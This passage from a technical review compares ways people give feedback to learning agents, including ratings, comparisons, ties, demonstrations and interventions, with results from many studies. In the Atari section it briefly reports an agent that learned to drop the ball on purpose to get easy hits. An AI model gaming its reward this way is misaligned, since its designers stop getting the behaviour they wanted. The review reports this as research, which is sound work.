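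Reaction times did not match the difficulty ratings. Caption participants reacted fastest to the pink circle while marking, the form they rated hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that participants had more opportunities to respond to the circle because they spent longer on each question. The result would also make sense if marking took a long time but little effort at any moment. Lander participants reacted more slowly during demonstrations than during ratings, but did not rate demonstrations as significantly harder. People need their eyes and fingers both to fly and to respond to the circle, so the delay may come more from that overlap than from mental effort.

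### Why a trillion options can be easier than two hundred

Koppol and colleagues expected feedback to be more burdensome when there were more possible answers and each answer was larger. For a landing of 20 steps, a thumbs-up rating and a pairwise comparison each have two possible answers. The slider, which selects one unbroken stretch of steps, has 210, and a demonstration has about a trillion. On this reasoning, the demonstration should have been by far the hardest.

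The researchers suggest that people take mental shortcuts instead of considering every possible flight or every word they know. A pilot chooses among four actions at a time rather than among a trillion flights, and the craft's position suggests which one to take. Someone who captions a photograph of a dog can type "dog" without considering the alternatives. Marking the best stretch of an attempt probably offers fewer shortcuts, because the labeller has to watch the whole attempt, remember it, decide what "best" means and set both ends of the stretch.

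The number of options also doesn't explain why people found comparisons harder than ratings with the lander, since both offer two. The amount they had to watch explains this better. They watched nothing before giving a demonstration, one video for a rating and two for a comparison. But marking also involves just one video, so its difficulty must come from producing the answer.

The study used the simplest version of each form, so the results may not extend to ten-point scales, rankings of five landings or robots with many joints. Demonstrations can also be physically tiring. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who guided a robot arm by hand rated the physical demand at 31.7, compared with 3.8 in a separate group that answered preference questions. Comparisons also become a burden when there are many. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) tested ways of personalising assistive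 robots, and participants found it less work to describe what they wanted in their own words than to compare every pair of robot settings.

Koppol and colleagues measured burden and confidence but did not train an agent on the answers. Someone can feel confident about a demonstration that is full of mistakes, and a tiring kind of feedback may still be worthwhile if it needs fewer answers. *Tell me why* (2024) argues that marking the better and worse parts of an attempt may be worthwhile for this reason, although it takes more mental effort than giving a plain preference. However, the paper's evidence of faster learning comes from a simulated teacher.

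### Prompting people or waiting for them to speak up

In all four forms, participants gave feedback when asked, but a robot that works alongside someone can also wait for the person to volunteer it. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies in which people's feedback trained robots. Half of the studies had fewer than 25 participants. Eight counted the answers people gave, but only five measured mental workload.

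The researchers then ran an experiment in virtual reality with 44 people from their own institute. Participants sorted objects in a simulated workshop while a robot delivered and collected crates. They also rated, with a thumbs up or down, whether the robot had kept enough distance from the people and robots around it. In one group, the question appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. In the other, participants opened it themselves whenever they wanted. Sessions lasted up to 15 minutes.

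The prompted group gave an average of 9.2 answers and the volunteering group 5.2. Coroiu and colleagues found no credible difference in NASA-TLX workload scores or in the time spent on each answer, and concluded that prompting provides more data without additional effort. That conclusion is too strong, because the workload estimate was too imprecise to rule out a difference in either direction. Also, if each answer takes equally long, giving 9.2 answers takes about three-quarters more time than giving 5.2.

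Volunteered answers matched how safe people felt more closely than prompted answers did. After the session, participants filled in a questionnaire on how safe they had felt. In the volunteering group, each additional unit on the normalised safety scale multiplied the odds of a thumbs up by about 2.9. In the prompted group, each unit multiplied the odds by only 1.07, so there was almost no relationship. Prompted participants gave a thumbs up 93% of the time, compared with 78% for volunteers.

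The prompted answers were also more predictable, so each provides at most 0.37 bits of information, compared with 0.76 for a volunteered answer. Over a whole session, the prompted group could therefore provide at most about 3.4 bits, and the group that volunteered answers at most about 4.0, even though it gave far fewer answers.

The prompts may have done badly because they appeared just after the robot finished a delivery. That may have encouraged a positive answer, and any uncomfortable moment might have passed some time earlier. The wording was also a problem for both groups, because the robot stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so its distance was always technically "sufficient". Prompts triggered by a close pass might have worked much better.

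The researchers also took their data on physical distance as a sign that volunteers were more sensitive to safety violations than the prompted group, but the data are compatible with no difference. If anything, the prompted group was more sensitive, since close passes made a thumbs up slightly less likely only in that group.

The researchers did not train a robot on these answers, so the result concerns how well feedback reflects perceived safety, not how well a robot would learn from it. They also excluded four people who gave no feedback, and a robot that relies on voluntary feedback would learn nothing from people like them.

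### Do labellers get worse as they get tired?

The experiments so far were too short to show much fatigue, whereas paid labellers may repeat the same task for weeks. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulates tired annotators, but it uses assumed fatigue levels because the literature review behind it found no published figures for how fatigue affects performance in specific tasks.

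The largest body of evidence suggests that the quality of people's work stays about the same as they do more tasks. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million annotations by crowd workers who described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other workers' answers. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checks. A worker's first five tasks predicted their accuracy at the end with an average error of 3.4 percentage points.

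These workers could take a break or leave at any time, and many who found the work tiring may have left before their hundredth task. In a follow-up experiment, workers whose quality was below the acceptance threshold tended to drop out instead of improving. The findings therefore apply better to people who choose to continue than to staff on fixed shifts. The tasks also had answers that other workers could verify, unlike many questions about preference.

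In a much smaller project, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell sharply from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the three increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which may be a sign that they were choosing labels without much thought.

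Fatigue is only one possible explanation for the disagreement. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, but 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The gaps were longer in later batches because those coincided with tests and deadlines. Abdulmumin and colleagues regard the time gap as the best predictor of disagreement, but with three students and one project they can't separate its effect from that of fatigue. Students who labelled the same tweet in the same minute may also have been working side by side, which could have inflated the early agreement.

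Labeling speed is a poor sign of fatigue. The students' median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of the speed-up came before agreement dropped. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) found that annotation times fall over roughly the first 25 tweets of a session, as they do when people learn a task.

Trainers often give less feedback as an agent learns, which could mean that they are tired or that they respond only to changes in its behaviour. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) tested the second possibility with crowd workers who trained a virtual dog. The workers tended to reward the dog's behaviour in the last round if the dog had behaved badly in earlier rounds, and to punish it otherwise. A designer who treats such feedback as absolute ratings may mistake a change in the trainers' standards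 for fatigue.

### Could strain change what labellers prefer?

If tiredness only makes answers more random, it lowers the rationality coefficient β, and collecting more answers can compensate. Tiredness would do more damage if it pushed many labellers' answers in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress may have this effect on people who compare language-model responses, leading them to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over ones that move on to practical help.

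The evidence for this hypothesis comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, some of whom see violent or abusive material all day with little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that people who compare responses change in this way, or that such a change has affected any particular model.

Their calculations assume that strain affects 20% of the answers and makes labellers 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response. A pair that would otherwise split evenly would then split 53 to 47, however many labels the designer collects. A reward model that fits this split exactly would score the comforting response 0.12 higher than the other. Reinforcement learning can magnify this difference, depending on the penalty for drifting from the original model. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the ideal policy's odds of giving the comforting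 response rather than the other would be 3.3 times the original model's.

Shared working conditions would also make the data less precise than they look. If 1,000 labellers work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their answers provide about as much information as those of 48 independent people. Both this correlation and the size of the shift are illustrative, and nobody has measured either among preference labellers.

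The proposed audit would look for traces of labellers' strain in the finished models. It would send each model 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, and check whether comforting language increases mainly on the distressing ones. The pilot, which has no results yet, would compare three training stages of one open model to test whether the measurements are reliable. Even a clear pattern wouldn't show that strain was the cause, because a company could have chosen a warm style deliberately. To establish the cause, researchers would need to follow individual labellers over time or compare their choices under neutral and stressful conditions, and an experiment that induces stress would need ethical review.

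## Are ratings, pairwise comparisons or rankings more reliable?

A rating depends on the labeller's own standards. If those become stricter during the day, a landing that earned four stars in the morning gets three in the afternoon. Stricter standards don't change which of two landings the labeller prefers, because they apply to both. According to Metz and colleagues, researchers widely use comparisons because they assume people find them easier.

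White, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a labeller comparing two crashes can pick the less violent one but can't report that both are bad. A labeller giving ratings can report this, and has to watch only one clip for each rating.

### Ratings are quicker to give

White and colleagues tested ratings and pairwise comparisons on 20 people who did not know the tasks. Seven taught a simulated cheetah to run, seven taught a simulated swimmer, and six taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and another 30 minutes choosing the better of two clips, in random order. The clips lasted one to two seconds.

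Participants gave 14.0 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. Each comparison requires watching two clips, so they got through more clips a minute when comparing (17.4) than when rating, and much of the extra time per comparison probably went on the second clip. The decision could also be slow. With the cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because participants had to compare very similar videos.

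In the questionnaires, participants said they found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging than ratings, and felt they had done the task better with ratings. They liked both equally, though, and one participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging. In Koppol and colleagues' lander task, participants also preferred comparisons, even though they found them harder.

To learn from ratings, the program has to estimate each labeller's boundary between good and bad. It sorts the rated clips by predicted reward and sets the boundary so that the share of clips below it matches the share the labeller called bad. If someone calls six clips out of ten bad, the boundary falls halfway between the sixth and seventh lowest predictions. Training then adjusts the predicted rewards until the clips fall on the sides that match their labels. Because each labeller gets only one boundary,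 the method accounts for some labellers being harsher than others, but not for a labeller becoming harsher halfway through.

The program also rescales the predicted rewards to run from 0 to 1 before checking them against the ratings. The reward model therefore has no fixed zero point, like one trained on comparisons. So a designer who wants to know whether a landing is good enough has to look at the boundary as well as the reward.

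Agents trained on ratings did at least as well as agents trained on comparisons, but this evidence is weaker than the evidence on speed. One participant's ratings produced a cheetah agent that scored below −10, when most scored above 20. Ratings did consistently better among the three best participants for each task, but the researchers chose those participants after seeing the results. The backflip had no score, so the researchers watched videos of the best agents and judged that the one trained on ratings came closer to what they wanted.

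Rating scales with more than two levels may help, up to a point. When one of the researchers rated cheetah clips on scales with two to eight levels, those with three to seven worked better than those with two or eight. The researchers suggest that people find it hard to attach a clear meaning to each level of a long scale.

### How steady are people's scales?

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, measured how consistently people rate the same clips. Ninety crowd workers watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half rated each clip good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. The second 100 clips were the same as the first 100, but nobody told the workers.

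Workers with two options gave the same answer the second time for 76.3% of clips. If the differences came from independent mistakes, about one answer in seven was wrong. Workers with the longer scale repeated the exact number for only 25.2% of clips, but came within one point for 58.2% and within two points for 77.7%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the longer scale is about as consistent if the learner tolerates small mismatches. This comparison may understate the longer scale's consistency, because evenly spread random answers would match 50% of the time with two options but fall within two points only 40% of the time on the longer scale.

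Many workers' standards shifted between the two halves. The change was statistically significant for 27 of the 45 workers who used the longer scale and 15 of the 45 who had two options, so a good/bad button reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it. Among the workers whose average moved noticeably, 48 became more generous and 26 became stricter. Workers also differed from one another. A typical worker's ratings differed significantly from those of 84% of the others on the longer scale, compared with 58% for good/bad ratings. The longer scale took no noticeable extra time, since both groups needed about half an hour.

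The same differences between people appeared when eight participants rated clips of simulated robots for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026). They used different numbers of rating levels and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true scores.

Yu and colleagues designed a filter called STEADY that interprets each rating relative to the labeller's other ratings, rather than to a fixed midpoint of 5. It first sorts 20 ratings into a positive group, above the labeller's average, and a negative group. It then puts each new rating in whichever group leaves the two groups further apart. Suppose a lenient labeller has given 8 and 9 to good moves and 5 and 6 to bad ones, and now gives another 6. Adding it to the positive group would leave the group averages 2.2 points apart, while adding it to the negative group would leave them 2.8 apart, so STEADY counts the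 6 as negative. It also gives more weight to ratings far from the opposite group and less to ratings between the two.

The researchers trained a separate agent on each worker's answers and ran it ten times on the real robot, where scores could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained on the longer scale with STEADY scored an average of 4.2 points more than agents trained on good/bad ratings, and 5.1 more than agents trained on the longer scale without STEADY. The extra levels helped only when STEADY was used to interpret each person's numbers.

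These gains may be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers developed and tested STEADY on the same workers' ratings. The workers also judged fixed recordings, not a robot that was improving as they taught it. STEADY keeps old ratings in its groups, so it probably handles someone who always gives high ratings better than someone whose standards change late in a session.

### Stars or pairs for a robot that learns cup-and-ball

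People teaching a robot have good reason to change their standards as it improves. In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues asked 30 people with little experience of robots to teach the humanoid robot Pepper to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Everyone started from the same unsuccessful demonstration. One group rated each attempt from one to five stars, and the other watched two attempts and chose the better one. Teaching stopped after five catches in a row or 80 attempts.

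With comparisons, the robot made its first catch after 18.9 attempts on average, compared with 36 for star ratings. Each comparison covers two attempts, so people gave nine or ten answers before the first catch, compared with 36 when they used stars. The robot caught the ball in 30% of all attempts with comparisons and 18% with stars. Teaching took about the same time, at 7.2 minutes with comparisons and 6.5 with stars.

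The questionnaires showed no significant difference in workload, usability, enjoyment or how competent the robot seemed. Participants replayed attempts slightly more often when comparing them.

In interviews, many of the star raters said they had changed their standards (ten according to the paper's text, six according to its table), but nobody in the comparison group did. Several star raters had given five stars when the ball came close to the cup, which left no higher rating for the first catch, and later kept five stars for catches.

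The two groups used different learning algorithms, so the researchers repeated the experiment with cameras instead of people. The cameras measured how close the ball came to the cup. The rating algorithm received this distance for every attempt, while the comparison algorithm received only which of two attempts was closer. The rating algorithm did slightly better, catching the ball in 25% of attempts compared with 19%, so a stronger algorithm cannot explain why people taught better with comparisons.

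People may still have understood the comparison algorithm better, because it adopted the chosen movement immediately, as a teacher might expect. The rating algorithm changed nothing until it had received ten ratings, and participants did not know this.

The results differ from those of White and colleagues partly because the two experiments set different limits. White and colleagues gave people 30 minutes with each form, which favours quick answers. Hindemith and colleagues limited the number of attempts, which favours the form that gets more out of each attempt. A simulator can easily produce thousands of clips, but a real robot has to physically perform every attempt, and in this experiment someone had to steady the ball before the next one.

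### Do both forms name the same winner?

If ratings and comparisons measured the same thing, the answer with the higher rating should also win a direct comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this on 500 pairs of answers from a language model. Thirteen crowd workers rated answers one at a time on a scale from one to seven, and thirteen others chose the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. The paper calls these choices "rankings", although each involves only two answers. The researchers combined three workers' judgements on each item, converted the ratings for each pair into a winner or a tie, and counted a match only if the comparison gave the same result.

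| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first answer | Comparison: second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: tie** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Ratings: first answer** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Ratings: second answer** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two forms of feedback matched in 40.6% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from unrelated answers with the same totals. They disagreed in about 59% of cases. The paper's introduction gives 58%, but its tables show that figure for an AI labeller.

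Most of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons involves ties. In 45% of all cases, one produced a tie and the other a winner. They produced opposite winners in only 14.2%. When both produced a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time. Ratings produced more ties than comparisons (41% against 31%) because workers rated about 80% of the answers above the midpoint, which left few numbers to separate one good answer from another.

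The disagreement also reflects differences between workers, since different people used the two forms. To measure agreement among workers who compared answers, Bansal and colleagues used a more lenient rule, which gives half a point when only one of the two judgements is a tie. Under this rule, agreement between a fourth worker and the combined choice of three others was 62.7%. The same rule gives 63% for the table above, so changing the form of the question altered the results about as much as changing the worker did. The two figures are not fully comparable, because one worker's choices are noisier than the combined judgements of three.

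The researchers also found that the form of feedback used in testing can decide which model looks better. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from the AI labeller because they had too little human feedback. A language model then wrote 64 answers to each of 553 prompts, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model.

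When people judged answers by comparing them, using the comparison-trained reward model to pick answers raised the language model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points over picking at random. Using the rating-trained reward model raised it by 5.3 points. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 points with the comparison-trained model and 5.0 with the rating-trained one. The comparison-trained model no longer led, but the 0.7-point difference is too small to mean much with 553 prompts.

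A likely explanation is that people notice different qualities when they see answers side by side. A reward model trained on comparisons learns to favour those qualities, and people who test it with comparisons notice them again. Raters give them less weight, so the model loses its advantage when raters test it. The paper does not establish which qualities these are. Its abstract describes raters favouring dense answers, but in one of its examples the raters marked down a dense answer that the comparison group preferred. A designer can guard against this by testing with both kinds of feedback, or with the kind closest to how people will use the system.

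### How well do labellers agree with one another?

Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, asked 420 crowd workers to compare pairs of answers to search queries. Five workers judged each pair on seven questions, such as which answer was easier to follow. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.19, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.41 after the researchers used a statistical model of the workers' judgments to identify and remove roughly the least competent quarter. After the same correction, agreement on four-point ratings was only 0.21, although this test covered just 47 answers.

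In this project, a rating cost about 12 cents and a comparison about 8 cents, based on total costs divided by the number of judgements. The rating form had a longer description of each quality, which may have slowed people down. Ratings would still be cheaper for judging a full set of answers, because six answers need only six ratings, but comparing each with every other takes 15 comparisons. With five workers, one question about all six answers would cost about $3.70 with ratings and $5.80 with comparisons.

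Agreement on comparisons also depends on which pairs people see. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to judge how well captions matched photographs. Two people agreed on 95% of pairs when the captions' earlier ratings, on a five-point scale, differed by an average of 2.6 points, and on 90% when they differed by an average of 1.2 points. A researcher can therefore make comparisons look more reliable by choosing easier pairs.

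Ratings and comparisons took about the same time in this study, at 10.2 seconds per rating and about 9.5 per comparison. Minni and colleagues cite another study in which people took 27 seconds to rate a painting and 10 seconds to compare two. Comparisons seem to be faster when it is hard to settle on a number, but slower when most of the work is watching or reading.

Ratings and comparisons matched most closely when experts gave them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 paintings on brushwork, colour, composition, mood and overall quality, first with ratings and then, after a two-day break, with comparisons. Before rating, they studied example paintings for each score, which they could look at again at any time.

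Even with this help, the experts agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them. Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into winners and ties for the same pairs, and agreement beyond chance was 0.31 for ratings and 0.37 for comparisons. All five experts in a group agreed on 29% of pairs when rating and 42% when comparing. The experts had already seen every painting once when they began comparing, which may have increased their agreement.

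The comparisons produced more agreement than the ratings, but they took 108 expert-hours in total, while the ratings took about 7. One expert's comparisons took about 7 hours and produced an order that correlated at 0.86 with the order from the whole group's comparisons. Three experts' ratings took about 1.4 hours together and correlated at 0.91 with the whole group's ratings. The two correlations use different reference orders, but they suggest that more raters can be a better use of money than more comparisons. Non-experts might gain more from comparisons than these specialists, who had years of practice and a detailed scoring guide.

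None of these studies asked people to put a whole set in order. A common shortcut is best–worst scaling, in which people see four items and pick only the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. Two picks therefore show the order of five of the six possible pairs, all but B against C. To score an item, researchers subtract the number of times it was picked as worst from the number of times it was picked as best, and divide the result by the number of times it appeared.

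One wrong pick can make several of those pairs wrong. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), agreement beyond chance between two people was 0.51 to 0.56 for the best of four texts and 0.62 to 0.65 for the worst, but about 0.40 when both picks had to match. These figures do not show whether best–worst choices are more reliable than pairwise comparisons, because the texts and labellers differ from those in the other studies.

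### Ties and "can't tell"

If a labeller has to choose between two equally good answers, the learner receives a random preference. A tie button avoids this, and people use it more when comparing models that are close in quality. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed language models, the median share of ties between two models is 11.4%, rising to 21.1% for such models.

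Designers then have to decide what to do with the ties. Suppose model A wins 40 comparisons, model B wins 30 and 30 are ties. Dropping the ties gives A 57% of the votes, but counting each tie as half a vote for each model gives it 55%. Dropping ties makes the better model look further ahead than it is. It can also waste much of the data. Bansal and colleagues discarded ties when they trained their reward model on comparisons, and 47% of the AI labeller's choices were ties.

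Counting a tie as half a vote for each option also hides the difference between indifference and disagreement. Option A scores 50% if ten labellers all choose "tie", and it scores the same if five choose A and five choose B. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that ties are a real part of people's values and that researchers should keep them separate from disagreement.

An extension of the Bradley–Terry model treats a tie as a third answer. With β = 1, its probability is:

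P(tie) = ν·exp([r(A) + r(B)]/2) / {exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + ν·exp([r(A) + r(B)]/2)}

Here ν measures how readily the labeller calls a tie. At ν = 1, two landings have a 33% chance of a tie if their rewards are equal, 31% if they differ by 1 and 18% if they differ by 3. So the learner can infer from a tie that the two rewards are probably close. Zhao and colleagues used this model in one of their two methods for turning comparisons into scores.

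The value of ν varies from person to person. Among the painting experts, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who used more ties tended to agree less with the group. A tie button reintroduces a private scale, because each labeller must decide how large a difference has to be to count.

People sometimes judge two options equal overall although each is better in a different respect. *EditReward* (2025) describes such ties between edited images. Its training method duplicates each tied pair and labels a different image as the winner in each copy. In a Bradley–Terry model with a single score, this pulls the two images' rewards together, just as splitting a tie evenly does. To learn what the trade-off was, the designer has to keep the separate judgements of each respect.

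"Can't tell" means that a labeller doesn't know which of two landings is better, whereas a tie means that they are sure the two are equally good. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a separate key for each answer. Without a "can't tell" key, a labeller who doesn't know has to guess or report a tie, and reporting a tie teaches the learner that the landings are similarly good.

Non-experts may not use a neutral option even when they have one. For about 20% of the pairs that Gienapp and colleagues tested, crowd workers reached no majority on most of the questions. When three of the researchers judged 30 of these pairs, they also failed to agree, but they chose the neutral option more often than the crowd workers, who tended to avoid it. Some of the crowd's apparent disagreement may therefore come from guessing between answers that hardly differ.

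### When to use each form

Ratings suit large collections of items that vary widely in quality, especially if each item takes a while to watch or read. They are also better when the designer needs to know whether any item is acceptable. They work best with few levels, examples of what each level means, and enough answers from each person for the program to learn how that person uses the scale. If each labeller gives only five ratings, a filter such as STEADY has almost no data to use.

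Comparisons are safer when labellers' standards are likely to change, as they do when a robot improves during teaching. They also suit projects where many people give a few answers each, and differences that are easy to see side by side but hard to put a number on. They take longer to view, but this is worthwhile when producing another attempt is more expensive than the labeller's time.

Asking labellers to pick the best and worst of four items makes sense when the items are short or share a prompt that takes time to read. With long videos, labellers have to remember all four. The argument for ranking whole sets depends more on how many pairwise comparisons each ranking provides than on evidence that people rank reliably.

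A project can also combine ratings and comparisons. Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to put the paintings in order and ratings to place that order on the one-to-five scale. For each quality within a type of painting, they chose three to six paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on and kept those paintings' scores close to the ratings. The comparisons determined the remaining scores. With these paintings as reference points, two ways of calculating the scores differed by an average of 0.16 points, compared with 0.28 without them. For training agents, White and colleagues suggest starting with quick ratings to teach the agent roughly what is good, then using comparisons to separate attempts that would get the same rating.

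## When is it better to have people demonstrate or correct than judge?

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. An untrained agent almost never manages this, so a labeller comparing clips of its play usually sees only failures. They can pick the better one, but neither clip shows the play they want. A demonstration gives the agent a stretch of good behaviour to start from.

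The drawback of demonstrations is that the demonstrator needs to know how to do the task, operate the controls well enough to do it, and spend the time, whereas a labeller only has to recognise a good result.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) measured what demonstrations add to comparisons in nine games. An expert game tester recorded three to nine attempts at each game, and the agent began by imitating them. It then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. In most runs, a simulated labeller provided the labels based on the game's score.

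Demonstrations helped greatly in four games. In two of them, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. In *Q\*bert*, demonstrations plus about 1,100 comparisons worked better than 6,800 comparisons alone. In most of the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference.

The tester's recordings lasted 12 to 84 minutes per game, while 6,800 comparisons would take about nine hours at the researchers' rate of 750 an hour. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. This calculation excludes the time the tester had already spent getting good at the games, which a non-expert would have to spend first.

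Demonstrations also supplied comparisons that nobody had to judge. The program paired clips of the early agent with clips of the tester and recorded the tester's as better. This helped in games that are hard to explore, but it hurt in *Breakout*, where the tester had missed the best strategy. In *Enduro*, where the agents could outplay the tester, even the ordinary use of demonstrations held them back.

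Some runs used contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning as labellers, and they mislabelled 5–10% of pairs. Adding random errors at these rates to the simulated labels reduced performance slightly in most games but severely in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The contractors also had their own ideas about good play. In *Montezuma's Revenge* they marked down deaths, which the game's score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout* they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart.

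### How much depends on the controls

An Atari player needs only a joystick and a button, but someone demonstrating with a robot arm has to position its gripper in three dimensions while turning it.

In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught a robot arm to pick up a peg, touch a measurement point with a probe, and wrap a cable. They guided the arm by hand, steered it with a joystick controller, or moved it with sensor-tracked hand gestures. Five had never guided a robot by hand, and seven had never used gestures. The robot replayed nearly all of the 168 demonstrations at least three times. The table gives the share of successful replays and the average length of a demonstration.

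| Control | Peg | Probe | Cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-guiding | 88%, 17 s | 83%, 20 s | 58%, 24 s |
| Joystick | 99%, 26 s | 80%, 39 s | 53%, 65 s |
| Gestures | 93%, 38 s | 72%, 42 s | 49%, 75 s |

The differences in success are weak evidence because each method had only 16 demonstrations of the peg task, so the gap between 99% and 88% is about two demonstrations. The differences in time are much larger. Joystick users had to break each movement into separate shifts and turns, which is easy enough when reaching straight down for a peg but awkward when lining up a probe. Gesture users lost time when the sensor stopped tracking their hand.

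Participants also found hand-guiding less demanding. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its mental demand at 1.7, compared with 3.9 for the joystick and 3.7 for gestures, although the joystick required the least physical effort. All of them called hand-guiding the easiest method. Five would choose it for similar tasks in future, and two would choose gestures. (The averages imply that only seven people filled in the questionnaire.)

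A successful replay shows that the recording was good, but not that a robot could learn from it. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) trained policies on one expert's demonstrations, and the best policies came from hand-guiding. In its user study, people found hand-guiding the easiest way to control the robot but did not want to use it to collect data on a large scale, because it was physically demanding and replaying the recordings took extra time.

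Dall'Alba and Boriero (2025), in *Towards an intuitive industrial teaching interface for collaborative robots*, found that a gamepad produced shorter paths with less force on the surroundings than hand-guiding did, but took longer. A designer may therefore prefer a gamepad when clean recordings matter more than the demonstrator's time.

### One demonstration, then questions

A clumsy demonstration can still show roughly what someone wants, and comparisons can settle the details. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, combine the two in a method called DemPref. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a lander's tilt and speed, and assigns a probability to every possible set of weights ω. The demonstrations determine the starting probabilities:

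b₀(ω) ∝ P(ω) · exp(β · ω · Φ)

Here P(ω) is the probability before any feedback, and Φ holds the total of each feature over all the demonstrations. The exponential is the numerator of the reward-rational choice formula. The method leaves out the denominator, which would require summing over every flight the person could have flown.

In the earlier example, either tilt or speed matters, each with a probability of 50%. A labeller demonstrates an upright but rather fast landing, which would be worth −1 if tilt matters and −3 if speed does. With β = 0.5, the demonstration favours tilt by e^−0.5 to e^−1.5, or 2.7 to 1, so the probability of tilt rises to 73%.

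The learner then asks the labeller to choose between an upright, fast landing and a slow, tilted one. If the labeller answers correctly 90% of the time, choosing the upright landing multiplies the odds of tilt by nine and raises its probability to 96%. Choosing the slow landing divides the odds by nine and lowers the probability to 23%, so one clear answer can outweigh a misleading demonstration.

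DemPref repeats this update after every answer. It asks the question with the highest expected information gain minus cost, and stops when no question's expected gain exceeds its cost.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as leaving them until the end. A demonstration is equally informative at either point, but the learner can choose better questions after seeing one. In their simulations, starting with demonstrations was consistently but only slightly better.

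A single demonstration reduced the number of comparisons the learner needed. One demonstration and 10 comparisons taught it as much as 35 comparisons alone on a simulated lander, 30 on a driving task and 20 on a robot arm. But three demonstrations were worse than one for the arm task, which is harder to demonstrate well. Poor demonstrations made the learner confident in the wrong weights, and the comparisons then had to correct them.

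The researchers also tested the method on 15 people, six with robotics experience, who used a keyboard to teach a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained one robot with five demonstrations and another with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants rated the second robot as better at the task and preferred that way of training (p < 0.05 for both). Many of the robots trained only on demonstrations did not reach for the goal, because they had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block.

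The researchers had picked these numbers of demonstrations and comparisons so that both methods would work equally well for a simulated person. The mixture worked better with real people, which suggests that their demonstrations fell further short of the simulation than their answers did. Several participants complained about controlling the arm, so the result might have been closer if they had guided it by hand.

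However, participants did not find the mixture significantly easier to use. The program took about 45 seconds to prepare each question, or 11 minutes for all 15, and one participant found the options hard to tell apart.

### Taking over when the robot goes wrong

A person can also watch the robot practise and take the controls when it starts to go wrong. This is an intervention, a form of correction made during the attempt. The person doesn't have to demonstrate what the robot can already do, and the new data comes from the situations where it is failing.

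Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, compared several ways of learning from interventions, including these:

| Method | What the program does with an intervention |
|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Trains the robot to imitate the person's actions |
| HIL-SERL | Adds the person's actions to the experience used for reinforcement learning |
| RLIF | Penalises the robot's steps just before the person took over |
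| Q-OIL | Gives the person's actions a bonus, so that the robot tries similar ones |

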